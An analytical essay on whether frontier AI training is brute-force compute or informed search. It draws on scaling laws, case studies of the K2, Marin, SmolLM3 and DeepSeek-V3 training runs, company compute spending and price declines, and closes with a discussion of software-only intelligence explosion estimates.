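Developers also find rules of this kind by experiment. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models with up to 375 billion weights. In small runs, the best learning rate fell with the square root of the number of active weights (the ones a model uses for each token), so a model with four times as many active weights should have half the learning rate. The team set the learning rates of all six models close to the values this rule gives.

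The evidence for the choice of batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, was weaker. The K2 team first planned to use 67 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's batch size. It then compared a scaled-down version of this batch with one about half as large on three small models, trying nine learning rates for each combination, or 54 runs in total. The smaller batch reduced the training loss of all three models by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On new text, it reduced the loss of two models by 1.1 and 0.4 per cent and slightly increased the loss of the third. The team still halved the batch size for its largest model.

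### What a loss forecast leaves out

A model's abilities can change much faster than its loss. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets ten steps in a row right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 per cent, its success rate rises from 11 to 35 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, its success rate is 60 per cent.

OpenAI dealt with this by forecasting the logarithm of the success rate, which turns the product of many steps into a sum. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it fitted

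−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems, because nobody can measure a success rate for problems that small models almost never solve. The method therefore can't forecast an ability that appears only in large models. OpenAI also reported a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

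Newer work suggests that loss and ability are more closely linked than they had seemed. Marin also forecasts scores on three benchmarks, including HumanEval. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models trained on repeated text and models trained on paraphrased text fell on the same curve when benchmark performance was plotted against loss on a fixed set of text.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages, but doesn't necessarily produce a more capable model. Wikipedia is easier to predict. Even on a fixed set of texts, the average loss can hide differences between kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025)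 trained 255 models to study how these differences change with scale, in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

Researchers can use scaling laws to choose between recipes they already have, though a scaling law doesn't explain why its recipe works or suggest a better one. For example, the K2 team forecast the benchmark scores of candidate data mixes at full scale, instead of picking the mix that did best in small tests. The forecasts led the team to use more web text.

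### Runs that go wrong

Forecasts don't prevent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can ruin a run. Engineers usually respond with a rollback, restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google had about 20 spikes while training PaLM, its 540-billion-weight model of 2022. Each time, engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had preceded the spike. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting their OPT model.

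The K2 team rolled back its largest run 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike in the loss, which at one point jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Restarting from just before that jump usually produced another spike within a few steps of the same place, until engineers went back 3,500 steps. The spikes then reappeared later in the run, which restarted more than 40 times from a single saved copy before a deeper rollback got it past that stretch. This was trial and error, although even the deepest rollback discarded less than 1 per cent of the run.

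The smaller K2 models show that a smooth scaling curve is weak evidence of stability. The team trained four of them on the same text with settings scaled by the same rules, and their loss curves nearly coincided after rescaling. But the team rolled back the 3.7-billion-weight model once and the 7-billion-weight model 43 times.

Marin had to change the architecture in the middle of a run. Its 32-billion-weight model had frequent spikes, so the team limited the size of updates, skipped suspicious ones, rebuilt the optimizer's internal records and tried a different optimizer. None of this worked for long. The team then added QK-Norm, which keeps the numbers inside the attention layers from growing too large, and the spikes disappeared. Other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm helps, but Marin had left it out because its 8-billion-weight model and a trial with 70 billion weights had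 been stable without it.

Later, Marin discarded the last stage of the run because the team had found test questions in the training data and a flaw in how its program shuffled the text. That stage had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the finished model's total. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens because of a bug in the code that splits a model's matrices across chips, which its small test models had not needed. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run completed in seven segments because of engineering problems unrelated to the recipe, with checks that each restart reproduced the earlier steps.

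If developers chose training recipes blindly, large runs should often fail. These runs had many problems, but their developers rescued every run. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because companies seldom report on runs they abandon.

### The "alchemy" dispute

While accepting an award in December 2017 at the field's main conference, then called NIPS, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances, such as in metalworking and glassmaking. But he complained that machine learning researchers relied on methods they couldn't explain, and he asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain them. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics,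 and that researchers had once neglected neural networks for years because the theory was missing.

In a well-known example, Noam Shazeer of Google tested gated layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). These layers compute two sets of numbers from the same input and multiply them together, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. One version raised the average score on a set of language tests from 72.8 to 74.0. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

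In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested many proposed changes to the Transformer. Most made no meaningful difference, but two of the gated designs improved results without reducing speed. All six K2 models use one of these two designs. Fedus and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, which may have disadvantaged changes that needed their own tuning. But the changes they tested had already been published and had presumably worked for their inventors, so untested ideas probably succeed even less often.

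Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly explained why gating helps. It studied very wide networks with two layers. Gradient descent removes some parts of the error faster than others, and the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is the condition number, κ. After t steps, the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, so reducing this limit tenfold takes about 2,300 steps if κ is 1,000, but only about 230 if κ is 100. The paper proved that gating lowers κ in this simplified setting, which assumes random inputs. In experiments on larger models, gating mainly sped up training and did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The proof doesn't cover Transformers, so a lower κ may not be the full reason gating helps them.

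Researchers still say that they often can't explain what works, though in milder terms than Rahimi's. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues called reinforcement learning for language models more art than science. Hugging Face wrote the same year that "reasoning alone isn't enough" when choosing a recipe. It gave the example of scientific papers from the arXiv archive, which seem like excellent training material but can make small models worse.

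Some choices begin with a theoretical argument. One K2 model uses a gate that multiplies the output of its attention layers. The usual gate can only multiply by numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't strengthen a signal. The team chose a function without that upper limit because an earlier theoretical result required larger values. The model also has another new component, so we can't tell from its good scores whether the argument about the gate was right.

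Rahimi complained about missing explanations, not blind search. A researcher who keeps only the changes that pass a fair test is using feedback, even without knowing why the changes work. Without an explanation, it is harder to predict when a choice will stop working, as Marin found when it left out QK-Norm.

### How much of the money goes to final runs

If most research compute goes to exploration, companies may seem to be mostly guessing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares three companies. The table adds Hugging Face's own figures for pretraining SmolLM3.

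| Developer | Total research compute | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 only | 437,760 GPU-hours | 63% |

The OpenAI total comes from press reports about investor documents. These reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. It estimated about $0.5 billion for the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced around that time.

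The largest of these was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low end of every range gives a total of about $130 million, and the high end about $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how uncertain the 9.6 per cent is. The figures are also old, and spending has grown greatly since then. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

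MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To calculate the training cost of most of the companies' models, Denain and Wu divided the estimated training FLOP by the useful FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million if the chips worked at 25 per cent of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour each. Within the ranges Denain and Wu considered for pretraining, it could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

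MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the company's video models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is too low for the remaining models, because the total still includes video research.

All of these shares measure spending, and experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If final runs took 10 per cent of the money and used 30 per cent of their chips' capacity, while everything else used 15 per cent, final runs would account for 18 per cent of the calculation.

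### Two readings of the split

Besides experiments, the rest of the money paid for synthetic data and models that companies never released, according to Denain and Wu, though one Epoch AI essay refers to spending outside the final runs as "experiment compute". Synthetic data can take a lot of compute. The K2 team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it. If a model with 30 billion active weights generated them all, this took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute for pretraining the largest K2 model.

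The development of SmolLM3 suggests that experiments are small tests that prevent mistakes in the full-size run, rather than blind trial and error. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which are tests that change one part of a recipe and keep the rest the same. Together they took 115,200 GPU-hours, or 42 per cent as much as the main run. Testing 100 changes at full size would have taken 100 times as many GPU-hours as the main run.

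A company with good judgement about what to try could still see 95 per cent of such tests fail, because each test is small compared with the main run. Hugging Face's standard test trained a model with a billion weights for a day and a half on eight chips, which used about a thousandth of the main run's GPU-hours. Twenty such tests would use 2 per cent of the main run's GPU-hours, and if only one of them found a change that saved 10 per cent, the company would still come out ahead.

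Cheap tests are useful only if their results also hold for large runs. Hugging Face has found that it can safely rule out a change that hurts a small model, but needs to test a change that helps for longer. This rule could lead a company to reject an innovation that helps only large runs.

SmolLM3 also isn't typical of the leading companies' work. Hugging Face started from a proven design, and its table covers a single model, while the company totals cover about a year of all kinds of research. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for thousands of small tests or for several failed runs as large as GPT-4.5, and the spending figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

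A log of experiments would show whether AI training is brute force or informed search. It would need to list, for each experiment, the proposed change, the result the researchers expected, the compute used and the outcome. The researchers' success rate could then be compared with that of random changes to the same recipe, since a rate by itself, such as the 3 per cent in Karpathy's autoresearch, means little. If the research is informed, the researchers' ideas should succeed more often than random ones, and their predictions should improve as results accumulate. The log would also have to include abandoned full-size runs and show how often changes that helped in small tests also helped at full size. Companies rarely publish records like these.

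## What the rising cost of training implies

Without such records, the public argument relies heavily on spending, which outsiders can observe more easily. Whether rising training costs are proof of brute force depends on which costs are rising and what the extra money buys. Costs have risen so fast, however, that many people take the rise itself as proof.

### What companies spend

The phrase "training costs" can mean the cost of the final training run or the cost of all of a company's research compute. Company totals often also include the cost of serving, which means running finished models for customers.

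The standard estimate of what final runs cost comes from Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2024 they found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 1,100-fold in eight years. They counted electricity and a share of the chips' cost based on how much of their working life each run used. By that measure, GPT-4 cost about $40 million. On that trend, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Compute grew faster than cost because a dollar bought more computation each year.

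Company totals are much larger than the price of a model because they also cover experiments and serving. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. Its 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, are consistent with that. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

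Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough separation of spending on research compute from the cost of serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, up 135 per cent. It also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but that exceeds the total for all compute, so it is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the total gives a better estimate of spending on research compute.

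| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers | about 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Remainder, probably mostly research | about 1.3 | about 6.5 |

The remainder grew about fivefold in a year and made up 73 per cent of the total. This figure is approximate, because serving costs can include things other than compute, and the company may count free users' requests elsewhere. For all of 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving, which puts research at 60 per cent of the two combined.

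Spending can also rise because chips get scarcer. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute expense in the third quarter of 2026, down from 2.08 times in the second. According to Sacra, an investor-data site, the company attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices. Such spending reflects how much a company wants compute, but it isn't evidence of how the company searches.

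### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The Chinchilla study of 2022 used a different formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, and the other two make up the reducible loss. Halving the second term takes 7.7 times as many weights (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the third takes 11.9 times as many tokens (2^(1/0.28)). Compute is proportional to N × D, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute (7.7 × 11.9). The exact figure is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, and their exponents imply about 49 times.

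The factors of a million and 90 are the increases in compute needed to halve different things. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible term, so its factor applies to the whole loss, which it predicts can be halved again and again. The Chinchilla factor of 90 applies only to the reducible part. Under the Chinchilla formula, a well-planned run of 10^23 FLOP ends with a loss of about 2.00, of which only 0.31 is reducible. With 90 times as much compute, the reducible part halves and the loss falls to about 1.85, a drop of 8 per cent. Kaplan's formula would predict a drop of 20 per cent for the same increase, so at this scale the Chinchilla formula predicts less improvement despite its smaller factor. It also makes halving the whole loss impossible, since 1.00 is below the irreducible 1.69.

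Toby Ord argued in his 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox* that returns this poor are a sign of brute force. An efficient method would not normally need a million times the resources to halve its error, and a method that does is substituting resources for insight.

One reply is that loss is a poor measure of how useful a model is. When loss drops from 2.00 to 1.85, the model gives the correct next token about 16 per cent more probability on (geometric) average. Over a passage of 100 tokens this compounds, making the whole passage about 3 million times as probable under the model. Small improvements per step compound in the same way on tasks that require many correct steps in a row, so success rates can jump while the loss hardly changes.

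Revenue figures give some support to this reply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If each extra dollar of compute had bought less and less of what customers wanted, one would expect the ratio to have risen. But revenue also depends on marketing, new products and how many businesses have started using AI, so the ratio can't measure the returns to training.

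### Why rising cost fits both views

Under blind search, the cost of each further improvement rises steeply. Suppose a laboratory draws training recipes at random, and their scores follow a bell curve. On average, it needs about 740 tries to find a recipe at least three standard deviations above the mean, 32,000 for four, and 3.5 million for five.

But costs can also rise steeply in well-understood engineering. At high speed a car works mainly against air resistance, and the power it needs rises with the cube of its speed, so doubling the top speed takes about eight times the power. Engineers know why and can calculate the power needed before building the car, so it would be odd to call their method trial and error just because fast cars are expensive.

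Language may also cause diminishing returns. Suppose a model needs the k-th most common fact with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.15, and it learns facts in order of frequency without wasting any effort. How often it lacks a fact it needs then falls in proportion to 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of facts learned, so halving that rate takes about 100 times as many facts. The returns are as poor as in the Chinchilla formula, even though the model isn't learning blindly, because each remaining fact is rarely needed. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for neural scaling laws in 2023.

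Ord is right about how much compute it takes to lower the loss, but this doesn't show that training is brute force. Brute force usually has poor returns, but so do many other processes. If anything, the shape of the curve is evidence against blind guessing within a training run. The number of guesses needed to find working weights grows exponentially with the number of training examples, whereas a scaling law is a power law, which rises far more slowly.

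Cases where the two views predict different outcomes are more useful evidence. If ability depends on compute alone, the cost of reaching a given level of ability should fall only as fast as chips get cheaper, and a model's ability should closely track its training budget. If knowledge also matters, that cost should fall faster, and a company that knows more about training should sometimes build a better model than a richer competitor.

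### The price of a fixed capability

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. The measurements behind the trend begin in 2023, according to the full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

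Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. Roodman and Bye put the decline at six times the historical pace for computing. They compare rates on a logarithmic scale, so a roughly 13-fold annual decline implies that computing got about 1.5 times cheaper each year (the sixth root of 13). On that scale, hardware would account for a sixth of the fall. The comparison is rough because the computing data end in 2001, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes.

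Competition can cut prices too, without any improvement in technology. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of sellers' margins, they looked only at open models, which many companies can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year for better methods. But over the same period, the price of running the best available models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

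Broader price indices show a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model ability estimated from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, but it did not fall in the final six months of that period. Other reasonable treatments of the data gave annual declines of between 29 and 59 per cent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used similar methods on a longer period and found an annual decline of 71 per cent, or 3.4-fold.

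These figures are lower partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, including models that are bad value, while Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that passes a threshold, which is what a buyer who shops around would pay. Zhu's main index is also per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. When he tried to measure the price of a completed task, he could not establish any decline, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch AI's result.

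In both indices, the price of an existing model hardly changes after its release, and nearly all of the decline comes with new models. This is some evidence that the decline is due mainly to better methods. If cheaper chips were the main cause, the prices of old models might fall too, though sellers may not bother to update them.

However, these are all prices for running a model, and a company can lower them by spending more on training. Training a small model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends costs more than training a larger model of the same ability, but the small model costs less to run. Distillation also makes small models more capable, but someone has to pay to train the large model first. The price of a fixed capability could therefore fall steadily while the cost of training rose. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency from better methods range from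 2- to 6-fold. That is faster than hardware improves but well short of 13-fold, and the estimates have serious problems of their own.

Prices are also a poor guide to tasks nobody could do before. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at 66 per cent a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. TechSpot reports that the cost of solving Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

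### What followers copy

Copying an ability from another model is much cheaper than discovering it. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 compares two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other only to imitate about 800,000 sample answers, most of them written by the much larger R1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, a standard test at the time, the first copy solved 47.0 per cent and the imitator solved 72.6 per cent.

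Followers as a group are not far behind the leading developers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics processor trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Both views predict that imitation will be cheap, so cheap imitation doesn't prove that the leaders waste their money. Opening a combination lock by brute force can take up to a million tries, but someone who has seen the number needs only one. A mathematician may need ten years of informed search to find a proof that a student can learn in an afternoon. Copying is easy in both cases, so the ease of copying doesn't show how the first person found the answer.

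The meaning of a follower's low training cost depends on what the follower copied. If a company builds a cheaper model using methods from a published paper, its success shows that knowledge can save a lot of compute. If it trains on the outputs of a leading company's model, it is reusing the results of that company's compute, and its own budget leaves out most of the real cost. Many followers do both, so their budgets alone don't show how much compute the published methods saved.

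### When money and results part

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a model that was cheap to train and did well. Its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the Meta model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

DeepSeek-V3's saving came almost entirely from the design of its network, as the published specifications show. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 therefore took 11.5 times as much computation. It also took 11 times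 as many GPU-hours, so the two companies got nearly the same amount of useful calculation from an hour on one chip.

That makes it a good example of an idea replacing compute, but DeepSeek did not invent mixture of experts. Meta's engineers knew about it but chose the older design, which needed more compute, because they thought it would train more stably. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million also covers only the final run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to its report. And DeepSeek's model still needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times what GPT-3, then the largest model, used in 2020.

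Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at most tasks and far cheaper to run. GPT-4.5 had been a very large pretraining run. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which at the time added more ability per dollar.

GPT-5 is an exception to the rule that more compute in the final run means a better model. OpenAI may not have needed less compute overall, since its total spending kept rising and much of the work behind GPT-5 probably went into experiments. Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief, because reinforcement learning had started with little compute and would soon need runs as large as any before.

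Heavy spending can also fail to produce good models. Meta spent about $70 billion on capital equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April, and the company postponed the largest, Behemoth. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's founder to lead its AI work, and offered very large sums to researchers at rival laboratories. These moves suggest that Meta thought it lacked people and know-how rather than chips. However, some of Meta's equipment serves its advertising business, so it did not outspend every rival on model training.

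SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has been renting out some of its computing capacity. Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for compute in the two Colossus data centres, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Later deals brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company that believed more chips would reliably give it the best model would have a strong reason to keep them, but SpaceX may just have preferred a guaranteed income.

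These cases rule out the crude version of the brute-force view, in which the largest budget wins, but not a version in which compute is necessary and only a few companies have enough to compete. People also remember these cases because they are surprising. Across the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, training compute explained more of the best scores than everything else combined.

### Who can afford the frontier and how long a lead lasts

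If compute matters more than knowledge, the companies that can raise the most money will lead, and fewer companies should be able to compete as training runs get more expensive. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Parekh. In 2025 it spent about 29 times as much on research compute as MiniMax did over roughly the same period. If knowledge matters more, a company like MiniMax can keep competing by making better choices, and newcomers who hire well can still reach the frontier.

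Diminishing returns complicate the first prediction, because they make it expensive to lead but also let rivals stay close for much less money. Under the Chinchilla formula, if the leader trains with 10^25 FLOP, a rival using the same recipe and a tenth of the compute ends with a loss less than 4 per cent higher. Whether customers would notice depends again on how much a small drop in loss is worth.

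A lead based on compute should last until somebody else builds an equally large data centre, which takes a year or more, and a lead based on an idea should last until researchers spread the idea by changing jobs or publishing papers. Neither kind seems to last long, judging by the price data. At the initial rate of decline that Roodman and Bye measured, a capability that costs a dollar when it first appears costs about 12 cents six months later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for being first, until competition and better technology remove it.

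The two views differ most about what would happen if spending stopped growing. Suppose compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better methods make it three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, which by the Chinchilla exponents removes 34 per cent of the reducible loss each year. If spending stayed constant, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, say 1.5-fold a year. If methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year and remove 21 per cent of the reducible loss, about two-fifths less than before. But if methods improve only because companies can test them on ever larger machines, the yearly reduction could fall as low as 6 per cent.

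A stall is a realistic possibility. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including leased chips. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers buy little, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. The company expects its revenue growth to slow.

Beyond a certain point, a company also can't scale faster than the world makes chips, whatever it is willing to pay. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving together. Acquiring all the rest would have increased its compute by a factor of seven to ten, but halving the reducible loss by scale alone takes a factor of about 90.

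### Progress with the same chips

Some researchers think progress could speed up even if the supply of chips stopped growing. In this scenario, called a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research. Each improvement in methods lets the same chips run more or better AI systems, which find the next improvement sooner.

Whether this would happen depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes methods four times as efficient. Suppose every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research that the same chips can do. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. Every doubling takes the same time if r is 1, and twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, in which case progress slows.

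Researchers usually estimate r from past data, when compute was growing fast, and scale-dependent innovations may make that estimate too high. With Davidson's invented numbers for mixture of experts, a company that made its runs a thousand times larger after discovering the method would measure a fourfold gain, compared with 1.1-fold at fixed compute. The first gain is more than 14 times as large as the second on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of r based on it would be far too high for fixed compute.

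Davidson accepts the objection in principle, but argued in November 2026 that its effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with the one before it, and compute grows much less in that time. Suppose a company's 2025 model used 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model used 3 × 10^25. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also use the new recipe to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

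On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is about three-quarters of 3.3, so r falls by about a quarter. That could still change the answer. An estimate of 1.5 would drop to 1.14 and stay above the threshold, but an estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.91, which would mean a slowdown instead of an explosion. Davidson stresses that all his numbers are made up and asks AI companies to publish the real ones, which they could get from runs they have mostly done already.

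In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

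Experiments are another obstacle, because they need chips too. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips can think up many changes, but they can't test more of them at full size than a small team could. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, so small experiments would become more informative. But if the benefits of the most valuable innovations only appear in large runs, researchers still need large runs to find them. Ideas could also be scarce. The agents that Owen and Bye tested achieved only 15 per cent of the gain from one human technique, though models have been improving quickly at AI research.

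Companies are acting as if the scenario were plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan built around AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. According to a post quoted alongside Naam's essay, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described research on self-improving AI as the company's top priority, and OpenAI ranks it above making models that sell. But both companies are also buying as many chips as they can, rather than relying on better methods alone.
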